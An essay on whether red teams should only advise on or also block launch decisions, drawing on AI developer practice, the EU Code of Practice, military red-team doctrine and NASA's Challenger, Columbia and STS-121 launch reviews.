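# Advisory and blocking authority for red teams over launch decisions

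## What a red team is and what power over a launch can mean

A red team is a group that looks for flaws in a plan, system or product by thinking or acting as an adversary would. Armies, intelligence services, computer security departments and AI developers use them, usually before the plan takes effect or the product goes on sale. The name comes from war games. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces it to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which blue pieces stood for Prussia and red pieces for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation, which ran military simulations for the US government, used red for the Soviet Union.

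Definitions of red teaming differ by field. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Red Teaming Handbook* (2021) describes it as the independent use of critical-thinking techniques to help an end user "make a better-informed decision or produce a more robust product". The ministry distinguishes a red team from a red cell, whose members adopt an adversary's viewpoint or persona. Computer security specialists do not make this distinction. The *red team* entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) covers a group with permission to imitate an adversary's attack on an organisation and so show the defenders what works. NIST's *artificial intelligence red-teaming* entry is broader, covering a structured effort to find flaws in an AI system, often in a controlled environment and together with its developers. A bill text from the U.S. House of Representatives (April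 2026) would include adversarial methods and simulated real-world conditions in a legal definition. Neither the British nor the NIST definitions give testers the power to stop anything.

A launch decision is the decision to put a system into use. This includes use inside the organisation that built it, because a model can cause harm before anyone outside has access to it. The European Union's *Code of Practice* (2025) for general-purpose AI, which developers may sign to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, is similarly broad. Its signatories decide whether to proceed with a model's development, its release on the market and its use. The decision-maker is the person or body that can approve a launch and is accountable for it, such as a chief executive or a board. A gatekeeper is a person or body whose approval the launch also requires. Gatekeepers are often not the testers. For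 example, a security committee may refuse approval after reading the red team's report.

Suppose an AI developer is four days from releasing a new model, and its red team has just found a way past the safeguard that should make the model refuse requests for dangerous help. The method works in the team's tests, but nobody yet knows how soon outsiders would discover it or whether the engineers can fix the flaw before the release. The chief executive, who makes the launch decision, has already announced the date.

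### Finding, judging and deciding

At this company, the red team finds the flaw, somebody must then judge it against a standard to see whether it is acceptable, and somebody must decide whether to release the model. The judgement requires facts that the testers may not have, such as whether a second safeguard would catch the same misuse. The decision also depends on matters that have little to do with the flaw, including promises to customers and the possibility of a smaller release to vetted users only.

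The *Code of Practice* describes these three jobs separately but gives them all to the company that signs it. Under Commitment 3, the company analyses each systemic risk (roughly, a risk of large-scale harm from a highly capable model), runs evaluations and estimates the probability and severity of harm. Under Measure 4.1, it compares the results with acceptance criteria set out and justified in its safety framework. It must leave a safety margin, partly because evaluations can miss some of what a model can do. Under Measure 4.2, it proceeds only if it has found the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must withhold or restrict the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment. Under Commitment 8, it defines who inside the company is responsible for what. The European Commission describes the safety chapter as relevant only to the small number of companies with the most advanced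 models.

After a red team finds a flaw, someone must still decide whether it is acceptable. Majumdar and colleagues point out that organisations need not address every risk their red teamers identify. They do expect a company to track the findings, rank them by risk, make fixes and check that the fixes haven't caused new problems, and they consider red teaming without that follow-up to be for show. A red team with a veto both searches for flaws and judges whether they are acceptable. It can forbid a launch but cannot order one.

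### Degrees of power over a launch

The powers that an organisation can give its testers form a rough scale, from the weakest to the strongest.

| Power | What it means | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Report on request | The testers report if the decision-maker asks | The chief executive asks what the red team has found and receives a memo |
| Guaranteed hearing | The decision-maker must hear the testers before deciding | The head of the red team presents the bypass at the launch meeting |
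| Comply or explain | The decision-maker follows the advice or gives written reasons for refusing it | The chief executive postpones the release, or signs a page explaining why she will not |
| Procedural hold | Nobody may take the decision until a test is finished or a report delivered, whatever the report says | The launch meeting cannot start until the report on the bypass has arrived |
| Temporary hold | The testers can delay the launch for a limited time, and a named superior can end the delay | The head of the red team stops the release for some days, and the chief executive may lift the stop |
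| Veto | The testers can forbid the launch, and the decision-maker cannot override them | The red team refuses, and the model stays unreleased until the team changes its mind |

Advisory authority is the right to report and recommend without any power over the outcome. It includes report on request, a guaranteed hearing, and comply or explain, but some of these are harder to ignore than others. Under comply or explain, a chief executive who rejects a recommendation has to write down her reasons. This creates a record that she knew of the flaw, which will make some launches look less attractive to her.

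A procedural hold requires the red team to report before a launch, but it doesn't determine whether the launch goes ahead. The chief executive may read a damning report and release the model an hour later. The hold can still be stronger in practice than its place in the table suggests. If the rule sets no deadline for the report, slow testers can delay a launch for longer than any temporary hold would allow. An override is a decision to launch despite a warning or a hold, and it is possible under every power weaker than a veto.

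Parts of the *Code of Practice* resemble the middle of this scale. Before a signatory places a model on the market, it must produce a Model Report for the EU's AI Office on the model's risks and safeguards. This requirement works much like a procedural hold, except that the company writes the report and so controls when the hold ends. The report must also explain why the risks are acceptable, under what foreseeable conditions that justification would fail, and whether and how independent outside evaluators influenced the decision to proceed. This is close to comply or explain, but the company must give reasons even when no tester has objected, and it gives them to a regulator instead of to the testers.

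An organisation can also use a rule-based stop, in which a failed test blocks the launch without anyone making a decision on the day. The developer in the example might have decided months earlier not to release the model if testers got past the safeguard in more than two of 100 standard attempts. If they succeed in five, the model is not released on the planned date. Somebody still uses discretion in choosing the threshold, the test and how much effort the testers put into it, but the main attraction of the rule is that these choices are made before the launch date is near.

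A rule of this kind needs a measurement that means the same thing each time. But CSET (2025), the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, reported after a workshop on AI testing that the field had no agreed best practices for red-teaming and that red-teaming of language models gave no quantifiable results about risk. Its suggested remedies included counting how many characters or words testers must change in a prompt to defeat the safeguards on different versions of a model. Even with better metrics, a rule-based stop catches only what its designers thought to test. If the red team finds a type of bypass that the standard attempts leave out, the model still passes, and the company still has to decide who may object to the launch.

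### Formal and real authority

The table describes rights on paper, which can differ a good deal from control. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) calls the right to decide "formal authority" and effective control over decisions "real authority", and attributes the difference between them to information.

Their model has a boss, who holds the right to choose a project, and a subordinate, who proposes one. At first neither knows what the projects are worth. The boss finds out with probability *E*, and a higher *E* takes more of her time and effort. The subordinate finds out with probability *e* and recommends the project that suits him best. A boss who knows the values chooses the project she prefers. A boss who does not know them approves the proposal, since a blind choice could turn out worse. The subordinate therefore controls the outcome with probability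 (1 − *E*)*e*. Suppose a chief executive has a 10 per cent chance of working out the answer to a technical question herself, and her red team has an 80 per cent chance. The team's advice then determines the decision 72 per cent of the time, even though only she has the right to make it.

How much effort the boss puts into investigating depends on how well the subordinate's wishes match hers. Her expected payoff is *EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB* − *g*(*E*), where *B* is her gain from her own favourite project, *α* is the fraction of that gain she can expect from the subordinate's favourite, and *g*(*E*) is the cost of informing herself. She does best to investigate until the marginal cost, *g*′(*E*), equals (1 − *αe*)*B*, so she gains less from checking as *αe* approaches 1. A competent adviser who wants what the boss wants therefore acquires real authority without any change in the rules, and an adviser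 whose advice the boss always takes has as much power over the launch as a gatekeeper.

Urgency has a similar effect. In a version of the model where the boss can investigate only after receiving the proposal, Aghion and Tirole show that she is more likely to rubber-stamp it when she has less time. When a launch is four days away, urgency may well give real authority to the product team rather than the red team. The model has one subordinate, but a launch has at least two groups of them. The product team proposed the release long before the red team objected, and a chief executive with no time to examine either case will tend to go with the plan already in motion.

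The model also gives a reason for caution about vetoes. A subordinate whose aims are far from his boss's may withhold information if she can overrule him, because the more she knows, the more often she will do so. A red team with a veto is in the boss's position, and the engineers who know the product's weak points are in the subordinate's. If the engineers care mostly about the release date, they have a motive to tell the testers less. That would hurt red teaming, which by NIST's definition is often done in collaboration with developers. When the two sides want much the same thing, the result can reverse, and subordination may encourage people to share what they know.

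A veto that nobody dares use is formal authority without real authority. This extends Aghion and Tirole's 1997 argument, in which the boss loses control through ignorance rather than fear. Their paper also considers a case that fits better, in which a boss lets work begin without her approval and can stop it later, but only at some loss. She steps in only when the gain from stopping exceeds that loss. For a tester, stopping a launch may mean losing a career. If the head of the red team expects to lose the job over a blocked release, he or she will use the veto only for an enormous flaw, and perhaps not even then. A veto can still have an effect without being used, because engineers who expect the red team to block a flaw may repair it first.

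### What red-team evidence can and cannot show

Any power over a launch is only as good as the evidence behind its use. One successful red-team attack proves that a weakness exists, but, as CSET stresses, no number of failed attacks guarantees that there is none. Suppose that a type of prompt gets past the safeguard once in every 1,000 attempts. A red team that makes 500 independent attempts has a 61 per cent chance of seeing no success at all (0.999 to the power of 500). If users later make a million such attempts, about 1,000 will succeed. Real attackers would probably do better, since they can repeat and share whatever works.

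A miss is a serious flaw that was present but that testing did not report. Too few attempts is only one cause. The company that organises the exercise chooses the testers and the scenarios, so its guesses about what could go wrong limit what they look for. Testers often examine a model by itself, while the product connects it to search engines and other services, where further weaknesses can arise. CSET calls the results a snapshot under specific conditions, and they can change if the model, its safeguards or the red team's membership changes. Even so, people often hear "we will red-team this model for safety" as a promise that the model will be safe afterwards.

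Positive findings also need care, because they can be false alarms, meaning reports of a serious flaw that is absent or does not matter. The bypass in the example is real, but its importance depends on things outside the test. CSET gives the case of an attacker who uses a language model to break into a network. How much the model helps depends on the attacker's skill, how the attacker uses the answers, and the network under attack. A test of the model alone does not include the network. CSET also proposes that testers run the same attacks on a version of the model without safeguards, to see how much difference the safeguards make.

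Red-team results support a power to stop a launch better than a power to certify one. A bypass that the red team can reproduce is a good reason to delay the launch while somebody judges how serious it is. An empty report is much weaker support for going ahead, and its strength depends on who did the testing, how long they had and what access the company gave them. If engineers change the safeguard and the red team's method then fails, the company has evidence that the change stops that method, but it has learned very little about methods nobody has tried.

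## Why military and intelligence red teams advise and do not decide

A bypass that engineers can reproduce every time is evidence that anyone at the company can check. Military red teams seldom have such evidence because they examine plans for operations that have not happened yet. Under the armed forces' handbooks, they have access to a commander but no power to stop the operation. Several arguments support this arrangement, and a company that copies military red teaming needs to know which of them apply to a product.

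### What the handbooks allow

Under the UK Ministry of Defence's handbook, a red team's sponsor sets the question, defines the scope and, if necessary, gives the team authority to carry out the task. This authority covers only the examination. The team then writes a report, briefs the sponsor or does both, and the planners whose work it has criticised will probably see the findings too. The ministry expects the sponsor to be ready to accept the findings and act on them, but it sets no procedure for this and does not require a sponsor who ignores the report to give a reason.

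The ministry has also moved away from separate teams. Its 2013 guide dealt with independent red teams, but the 2021 edition that replaced it mostly teaches people to apply red-teaming techniques to their own work, because separate teams take time to set up and use scarce staff. Where the ministry still recommends a team, it prefers one formed for a single project, ideally with six members, some of them subject experts and others intelligent outsiders. A team that disbands after its report can't oversee a decision made months later.

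In May 2016, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff published Joint Doctrine Note 1-16, a nonbinding note on command red teams. The Federation of American Scientists reported in *Red Teams Needed to Critique Military Operations* (2016) that the note treats independence from the main planners and the intelligence staff as a precondition for success. Red teams should be "organizationally, physically, and intellectually separate" from intelligence, and different people should approve each group's products even when both study the same problem. Otherwise, the pressures that shape the intelligence staff's conclusions would also shape the red team's. This independence protects the content of the advice but gives the team no say in what the commander does with it.

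Even binding doctrine would leave the commander in charge. The preface to one Joint Chiefs of Staff publication describes its guidance as authoritative but allows departures from it when, "in the judgment of the commander, exceptional circumstances dictate otherwise".

The US Army's Training and Doctrine Command (TRADOC) described its plans for red teams in a booklet from about 2008. It planned to add three to five officers to the staff of each division, corps and army-level headquarters. They would work for the commander or the chief of staff, mostly alongside the planners. Their tasks included helping to frame the problem, challenging assumptions, presenting the views of enemies and partners, anticipating consequences and reviewing plans for weaknesses. TRADOC wanted the team's leader to hold a rank comparable to that of the main staff officers (a colonel, at a corps) so that the two sides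 would talk to each other. It also said that red teams do not replace existing staffs or their products.

The Navy Warfare Development Command's *Maritime Commander's Red Team Handbook* (2011), a guide rather than doctrine, gives the fullest advice on when a red team should speak. It recommends that the team take part in every phase of planning, largely in the background. The team should avoid briefing in staff meetings and instead take its recommendations to the lead planner. It should start early, because a late objection forces the planners to revisit finished steps. Its leader must still have a direct line to the commander.

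In return, the commander owes the team what officers call "top cover", meaning protection from the people it criticises and serious consideration of its work. The Navy Warfare Development Command tells commanders they have a duty to withstand challenges "without executing the messenger". In Armed Forces Journal's *Risking critique*, an advocate of red teams compares them to the medieval court jester, who was fairly safe from his lord's anger as long as his antics were clever and served the court. Like the jester's protection, top cover lasts only as long as the person in charge chooses to give it.

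These arrangements come close to guaranteeing the red team a hearing, which is more than reporting on request but less than a veto. The team can reach the commander, but the commander can decide without waiting for its report and reject its advice without explaining why.

### Two red teams and their advice

Major General James Amos commanded the Third Marine Aircraft Wing in Iraq in 2004 and 2005. His red team, officially the "fusion cell", had 15 members, most of them experienced officers. It also had a specialist on Sunni Arabs and a civilian analyst. *MEF and MEB Red Teams* (Rega, 2013) reports that Amos told the cell to keep assessing how the wing operated, to speak up when something made no sense and to offer him alternatives. The cell also studied changes in enemy tactics and the effect of the wing's actions on local people, and it briefed Amos every day.

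Rega, a Marine major who had served on red teams, considers the cell a success and reports that its work influenced how the wing viewed its problems. This is evidence that the cell had influence, but not that its advice was right. Amos, at least, was convinced of its value. He later became Commandant, the head of the Marine Corps, and in 2010 he ordered red teams for its expeditionary forces and brigades.

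The red team at US Central Command, the headquarters responsible for plans in Afghanistan and Syria, had less success. In *Who Stress-Tests U.S. War Plans?*, Gerber (2026) describes her time on the team in 2012 and 2013. The command's plans assumed that Afghan forces could keep the Taliban from power after the international military mission ended, and that civil war would soon bring down Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad. The red team disputed both assumptions. The planners acknowledged the alternatives but struggled to act on them. They had no clear process for writing a formal contingency plan without an explicit order, and no incentive to complicate their work. They also did not have to show the alternatives to the decision-makers.

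The Taliban took Kabul in August 2021, and Assad stayed in power until December 2024, so the team's doubts look right in hindsight. But both examples come from one participant's account, and a fair judgement of the team would also have to consider the warnings that did not come true.

It's hard to see how a veto would have helped either plan. If the red team had vetoed the Afghan plan, the Afghan army would have been no stronger and the international mission would still have been due to end. The command needed a second plan in case its assumption failed, and the red team couldn't have made anyone write one by vetoing the first.

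Gerber instead proposes a duty to respond, modeled on Intelligence Community Directive 203, a rule for US intelligence agencies. Since its 2015 revision, the directive has required analysts to identify their core assumptions, present credible alternatives and document why they set those alternatives aside. Under Gerber's proposal, commanders would hear the red team's findings and planners would record their reasons for rejecting them. This combines a guaranteed hearing with a form of comply or explain, although the planners would do the explaining rather than the commander.

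### Reasons for leaving the decision with the commander

Commanders answer for what their forces do, including casualties and defeat. The US Army's former red-team school, the University of Foreign Military and Cultural Studies, taught on the same premise. Its *Red Team Handbook* says that groups supply advice, but decisions are "normally made by a single person". If a red team could forbid an attack, the commander would have to answer for the results of staying put, even though people with no troops or mission of their own had made that choice.

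This is a good argument against an absolute veto, but it does not rule out weaker powers. Commanders already work under orders, rules of engagement and the law of war, and they remain responsible for what they do within those limits. If a named superior can lift a hold, one identifiable person still makes the final decision. Requiring written reasons may even strengthen accountability by leaving a record.

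Another argument for keeping red teams advisory is that they don't produce pass-or-fail results. TRADOC's list of red team tasks contains no test that a plan could fail. UFMCS trained its students to gather a wide range of ideas from a group and then narrow them to a few options for the decision-maker. The UK Ministry of Defence comes closest to grading a plan with its assumptions review, in which the team rates each assumption as supported, caveated or unsupported. Planners re-examine an unsupported assumption and make adjustments, but the rating doesn't fail the plan.

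Central Command's dispute over the Afghan forces shows why a pass mark would be hard to set. Nobody could run the withdrawal 100 times and count how often the government survived, so the red team and the planners were left with different judgements. A veto would have let the red team's judgement prevail, even though the red team didn't have to carry out the plan.

This reason does not apply when testers can measure the outcome. A computer security red team can see whether it got into the network, and US weapons testers, who have written requirements to test against, can by law hold up a purchase. The case for limiting a red team to advice therefore depends on the question it has to answer. A team can offer only an informed opinion on whether an ally will fight, but it can test whether a safeguard blocks a known attack and report the result.

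Commanders also have no safe default, because an enemy may attack while they wait or the chance to act may pass. UFMCS warned its students that events can overtake a decision before anyone makes it. A red team whose only power is to block action could therefore move the force from one danger into another, perhaps a worse one.

But much military planning does not happen under such pressure. As Gerber points out, planning is continuous, and teams often revisit their plans as conditions change. Holding a contingency plan for two weeks in peacetime would usually take some staff time and little else. Gerber answers complaints about delay by saying that commanders can correct a mistake in the briefing room without casualties. The Navy Warfare Development Command likewise wants red teams in place before major problems arise and before the organisation spends major resources. The danger of waiting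 is a strong reason not to let a red team stop an attack on the morning it is due to begin, but a poor reason not to let it pause a plan several months earlier.

### Candour, access and the separation from policy

A red team learns about a plan mostly from the people who made it, who may not welcome the scrutiny. The UK Ministry of Defence lists resentment and mistrust first among the drawbacks of outside red teams. Rega quotes a general as saying that red teaming activates a staff's "antibodies", especially before the staff trusts the team. A veto would give planners another reason to keep their doubts to themselves, as Aghion and Tirole's model predicts when the two sides want different things.

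The ministry also warns that an unscrupulous end user may employ a red team for "hatchet jobs". A veto would make the team more useful for that purpose, because officers who wanted to block a rival's plan would have to persuade only the red team and not the commander.

These fears are reasonable, but the handbooks don't measure how much a veto would add to them. The ministry and Rega describe resentment of teams that can only advise, so criticism alone must cause some of it. Rega's account of the Marine wing even suggests that power can help a red team gain cooperation. Other staff sections cooperated moderately with the fusion cell because Amos cared about it. Orders from above can get a red team into a meeting, though they can't make the people there speak frankly.

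A red team that depends on goodwill may soften its findings to avoid upsetting anyone and losing its next invitation. Rega warns that the bureaucracy can "capture" a red team, making it subordinate to the organisation it should be challenging.

Rega and the Navy disagree about when a red team should go to the commander. The Navy Warfare Development Command considers regular and frequent access to the commander one of the most important parts of red teaming. Rega would have the team raise problems at the lowest possible level and involve the commander only when all lesser means have failed. The two positions are compatible if the team has a right of direct access and rarely uses it. Planners can then fix their mistakes without embarrassment, and they know that the team can take a problem to the commander if they ignore it.

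Intelligence services also deny red teams a veto because they customarily keep analysis separate from policy. Analysts describe the world, and elected leaders and their officials decide what to do about it. This separation is meant to stop a preferred policy from biasing the estimates that inform it. The UK ministry illustrates the risk with its summary of the Chilcot Inquiry into the Iraq war, which criticised the "misleading and unjustified certainty" of statements about weapons of mass destruction.

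Analysts with a veto would have a stake in the policy. A forecast that Assad will survive is useful to a government whether or not it wants to topple him. If the same forecast could forbid an operation, supporters and opponents of the operation would lobby the analysts, who might begin wording their forecasts to influence the decision. This is a sound reason to separate writing estimates from acting on them. An estimate could still be grounds for holding an operation, but the power to hold it should probably belong to someone other than the analysts.

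### When commanders need not have a red team

Commanders who are not required to follow a red team's advice are usually not required to have a red team at all. Senior officials who do have one may pay it little attention. The Navy Warfare Development Command admitted in 2011 that policymakers had rejected or disregarded the results of red teaming on strategy more often than not.

Much of the American system has since disappeared. The Army closed its red-team school in 2021 without naming a successor, and Gerber reports that many commands gave up standing red teams while keeping red cells to play the enemy. She blames shortages of time and resources, and resistance to being challenged.

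Oren (2026), in *Maximize Your Returns*, an article in the US Army War College's journal, finds that the Army lacks trained red-team members at all levels, especially in divisions, brigades and battalions. A September 2024 search of the Army's personnel structure found 235 red-team positions across the active Army, the National Guard and the Army Reserve. The Army's planning manual mentions red teaming 10 times in more than 400 pages, while the Marine Corps equivalent mentions it 61 times.

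Oren reviewed doctrine and historical cases and interviewed military experts. His notes cite two interviews, including one in which a retired brigadier general credited red-team analysis with helping the 7th Infantry Division in the US invasion of Panama. The general was speaking in 2024 about a 1989 operation that had gone well, and it is difficult to know how much the analysis contributed. Oren does not compare the results of units with and without red teams.

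The article is better evidence that red teams are scarce than that more of them would improve results. The number of positions does not measure how many commanders listened to the people in them, and counting words in a manual is a crude guide to practice. Oren proposes restoring the school, training people down to battalion level and involving them in every stage of planning. He doesn't ask for power over the commander's decision, so a commander could still hear the team out and keep the original plan.

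### Which reasons carry over to a product launch

The danger of waiting in military operations mostly does not apply to AI releases. The AI developer that is four days from a release can usually keep its existing model in service while somebody assesses the bypass. It may lose sales, customers' goodwill and perhaps its lead over a competitor. These losses can be large, but they are unlike the harm of leaving soldiers exposed to an attack. A company can also release a product to a few customers first, whereas most invasions cannot be tried on a small scale.

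A company is sometimes in a position closer to the commander's, because delaying a launch can leave people exposed to harm. This happens when the new version repairs a dangerous flaw in the one people already use, or when customers need the product in an emergency. A rule for holding launches should allow for these cases, but they are a weak reason to deny testers the power to hold other launches.

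Like the questions at Central Command, some questions about a launch have no pass mark, such as whether criminals will take an interest in a new capability or how a foreign government will respond to it. A red team can do little more than advise on these. Other questions have answers that a second team can check, including whether a known attack still defeats a safeguard and how often. A company could let its red team hold a launch over a result that a second team can check, and only advise on the rest.

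The need for one accountable decision-maker applies to companies too, because a chief executive answers to a board and sometimes to a court. As in the military, this is a reason against a veto that nobody can lift, but it leaves room for a temporary hold. The argument is somewhat weaker for a company. A commander's own troops suffer from many of the commander's mistakes, while a bad release may harm people who never used the product. An executive who will not bear most of the harm has less reason to be careful, so a check by somebody else is more useful.

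Candour matters at least as much in a company, since engineers with a release date to meet may withhold information from a red team that can block the launch. The custom of separating intelligence from policy suggests a partial solution, in which the red team reports its findings and a gatekeeper outside both groups decides whether to hold the launch. Engineers may still withhold information because they will know that the report goes to the gatekeeper.

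## How spaceflight stops a launch, and who can overrule a no-go

NASA asks engineers and safety officials to sign for a launch as well as comment on it, so they formally have more power than a commander's red team. Each answers "go" or "no-go". In the last minutes before a launch, a single no-go holds the rocket and nobody has to win an argument, which is why *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) offers the launch poll as an example for AI developers. In the reviews days or weeks earlier, when managers still have time to argue, a senior official can overrule a no-go.

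### From the first review to the last poll

NASA's *Launch Services Program Pre-Launch Readiness Reviews* (2005), a directive the agency renewed in April 2025, covers NASA spacecraft that fly on commercial rockets. It requires three reviews and a poll.

| Step | Time before launch | What NASA decides |
|---|---|---|
| Launch vehicle readiness review | 30 to 60 days | Whether to start joining the spacecraft to the rocket |
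| Flight readiness review | 3 to 12 days | Whether to begin final preparations |
| Launch readiness review | At least 1 day | Whether to start the countdown |
| Final poll | About 5 minutes | Whether to enter the last part of the countdown |

At the end of the launch readiness review, several people sign a certificate of flight readiness, including NASA's launch manager, the spacecraft's mission director, the rocket contractor, an official from the launch range, and independent technical authorities for safety and for engineering. In the final poll, the launch manager asks the mission director, the technical authorities and any other NASA groups he or she has chosen. All must say "go" before the countdown can continue. From then on, nobody may waive a mandatory launch constraint, which implies that somebody may waive one earlier. Under the directive, a person who gave a no-go can change that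 answer at the next attempt.

The space shuttle, which flew from 1981 to 2011, had a longer chain of approval. The Rogers Commission, the presidential commission on the Challenger accident, described it in 1986. Contractors certified their parts of the shuttle in writing, followed by project managers at NASA's centres and then the shuttle programme manager. The associate administrator for space flight chaired the flight readiness review about two weeks before launch. Forty-eight hours before launch, a Mission Management Team took over and dealt with new problems. In NASA's published countdown, the launch director, the management team and the test director each polled their own people during a planned pause with nine minutes left on the countdown clock. Launch directors still poll their teams. For example, Local 10's *NASA Artemis II* (2026) listed a poll 17 minutes before launch for the Artemis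 II Moon mission in April 2026.

The shuttle was easiest to stop near the end of the countdown. Under NASA's *Launch Commit Criteria and Background*, the rulebook for the shuttle countdown, the launch team could ask the test director for a hold at any point up to 31 seconds before launch. In the last nine minutes, they could also ask the operator of the launch computer for a cutoff, and the operator was supposed to comply. The computer stopped the count automatically if a measurement went out of tolerance. At that stage a false alarm usually leads to a delay, and a debate could take longer than the time left.

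The flight readiness review works differently from the final poll. Kestenbaum (2006) reported that hundreds of people attended the shuttle's reviews and that about 20 senior officials voted at the end. If each official had an independent 5 per cent chance of objecting to a sound flight, at least one would object to 64 per cent of sound flights. Requiring unanimity is more practical in the final poll, where much of the work is checking systems against limits set in advance.

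### Challenger and the burden of proof

Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing the seven people on board. The Presidential Commission traced the accident to failed seals in a joint of the right booster rocket. The evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had tried to stop it.

They spoke by telephone with managers from NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which was responsible for the boosters. Thiokol recommended waiting until the rubber O-rings that sealed the booster joints were at 53°F (12°C) or warmer, because no shuttle had flown with colder ones. The forecast for launch time was about 26°F (−3°C). On the flight at 53°F, hot gas had leaked past the first seal in two joints and left black soot in the grease. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, said that sealing a joint with cold rubber was like pushing a brick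 into a crack instead of a sponge.

The evidence was suggestive but incomplete. Gas had also leaked on a flight at 75°F, although Boisjoly said the leak was smaller. When asked to quantify his concern, he could not. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights under the old ones. He argued that a 53°F limit might delay the shuttle until April. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch if Thiokol objected.

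Thiokol briefly had something close to a veto. Its managers asked for a five-minute break, which lasted about 30 minutes. Jerald Mason, a senior vice president, told Robert Lund, the head of engineering, to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat". Boisjoly and a colleague kept arguing against a launch, but four managers, including Lund, made the final decision without polling the engineers, and Thiokol recommended launching. Mason later testified that NASA's comments had made little difference to him, and Mulloy denied telling the company to reconsider. The Presidential Commission concluded that the managers had changed their position at Marshall's urging, against their engineers' views, to accommodate a major customer.

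Thiokol normally had to show NASA that its boosters were ready. But that night, Lund testified, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready." Commission member Richard Feynman pointed out that the engineers could never have proved that all the seals would fail, since five of them held. The same evidence would have stopped the launch if the managers had asked whether Thiokol could show the boosters were safe in the cold. An AI company's red team would be in much the same position if it could delay a release only by proving that criminals will find a bypass.

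The next morning, NASA and Rockwell, which built the orbiter (the part of the shuttle that carries the crew), had a similar exchange about ice on the launch pad. A Rockwell vice president said the company "cannot assure that it is safe to fly". Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle programme manager, took this as a reservation and went ahead. Rockwell's head of engineering later acknowledged that he had never used the words "no-go". The Commission found Rockwell's recommendation ambiguous, but it also criticised NASA for seeming to demand proof that the launch was unsafe. Ice did not cause the accident, but the episode shows that a qualified answer may count for little in a poll that offers only "go" and "no-go".

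Thiokol's original recommendation never reached the people in charge of the launch. Aldrich, the associate administrator Jesse Moore and the launch director Gene Thomas all testified that they had not known about it. Mulloy telephoned Aldrich shortly after the conference ended, but only about bad weather facing the booster recovery ships. He considered the seals a matter for his own level of management because the cold broke no written launch rule. Thomas said that he would have stopped the launch had he known. He said this in hindsight, but the Commission also thought a launch would have been highly unlikely if the decision-makers had known all the facts.

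After a 1985 inspection found damage to a backup seal, Mulloy placed a formal launch constraint on later flights. He then waived it for six flights in a row before Challenger's last one, and neither Moore nor Aldrich knew about the constraint or the waivers. A hold gives little protection if the manager who imposes it can also lift it without telling anyone above him.

A guaranteed hearing with Moore or Aldrich might have been enough to stop the launch, and it would have left the decision with them. Engineers with a veto might well have used it, since Boisjoly said that nobody in the room at Thiokol had made a single statement in favour of launching. But he also told the Commission that managers were entitled to hear an engineer's advice and decide otherwise. A veto for the company would have added little, because its managers had already given up the one Hardy had offered them.

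### Columbia and control over waivers

The Presidential Commission called NASA's safety work before Challenger a "silent safety program". It judged that four of the five failures of communication or organisation that Aldrich had described were directly related to faults in that programme. The Commission recommended a new safety office whose head would report directly to the head of NASA, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Panel Blames Shuttle Disaster on Poor Design, Management*. NASA's *Implementation of the Recommendations* records that it also recommended a safety panel to advise the shuttle programme manager on launch rules, flight readiness and risk. The Commission also wanted an independent committee to oversee the redesign of the boosters. The office and the panel would make it harder for a project manager to keep bad news from his superiors, but those superiors would still decide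 whether to launch.

On 1 February 2003, the shuttle Columbia broke up while returning to Earth, killing its crew of seven. During launch, a 1.67-pound (about 760-gram) piece of insulating foam had come off the external fuel tank and made a hole in the left wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (CAIB) found a safety culture "straining to hold together the vestiges" of a once robust programme. It had expected a vigorous safety organisation, unlike the one in place at the time of the 1986 Challenger accident.

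The CAIB wanted to take control of technical standards away from the people trying to meet a schedule. According to Spaceflight Now, it called for an independent Technical Engineering Authority responsible for technical requirements and all waivers to them, and an independent safety organisation with direct authority over safety work at every level. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," board member Stephen Turcotte said in a report by Warwick. The board required a detailed plan for these changes before the shuttle flew again.

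This power differs from a launch-day veto because the authority would set a limit months earlier, and the programme would need its consent to exceed it. Under such a rule, Mulloy would have had to persuade somebody outside the shuttle programme each time he wanted to waive his constraint on the seals. The rule would have helped less on the night before the launch, because control over waivers only helps with dangers already covered by a requirement, and NASA had no temperature limit for the joints that anyone needed to waive.

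NASA placed an Independent Technical Authority in the office of its chief engineer, outside the shuttle programme's chain of command. The Return to Flight Task Group, which assessed NASA's response to the board, judged in its report on SpaceRef that this met the intent of the management recommendations. NASA also created an Engineering and Safety Center to run its own tests and reviews. According to a set of critical observations, also on SpaceRef, NASA's leaders concentrated on the 15 recommendations they had to meet before the next flight and missed chances to address the dysfunctional behaviour that investigators kept finding.

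### The two no-gos on STS-121

The chief engineer and the head of safety soon openly disagreed with the administrator. In June 2006, NASA was preparing the shuttle Discovery for STS-121, the second shuttle flight since the loss of Columbia. On the previous flight, a one-pound piece of foam had broken off the external tank. NASA had removed the part it came from, but engineers were still worried about the ice-frost ramps, foam coverings over 37 metal brackets on the tank. The largest known piece to come off a ramp in flight weighed about 0.09 pounds. Computer models allowed for pieces of up to 0.2 pounds, which could destroy a shuttle if they came off at the worst time and place.

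The shuttle programme rated the danger "probable/catastrophic". No shuttle had ever flown with a system in that category, according to *Officials tell reporters about 'no-go' shuttle launch votes* (Harwood, 2006). The rating didn't ground Discovery, but it meant that more senior officials had to make the decision. In NASA's *STS-121 Post Flight Readiness Review Briefing* (2006), the programme manager, Wayne Hale, explained that the risk was too high for him to accept by himself, but he recommended that his superiors accept it for a few flights.

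After two days of discussion, everyone on the review board voted go except Bryan O'Connor, the safety chief, and Chris Scolese, the chief engineer, who voted no-go. NASASpaceflight's *Dissent against STS-121 launch was widespread* (2006) reported further opposition from three NASA centres, and engineers at Marshall predicted that foam would come off the ramps four times during the flight. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled the two officials and approved a launch on 1 July.

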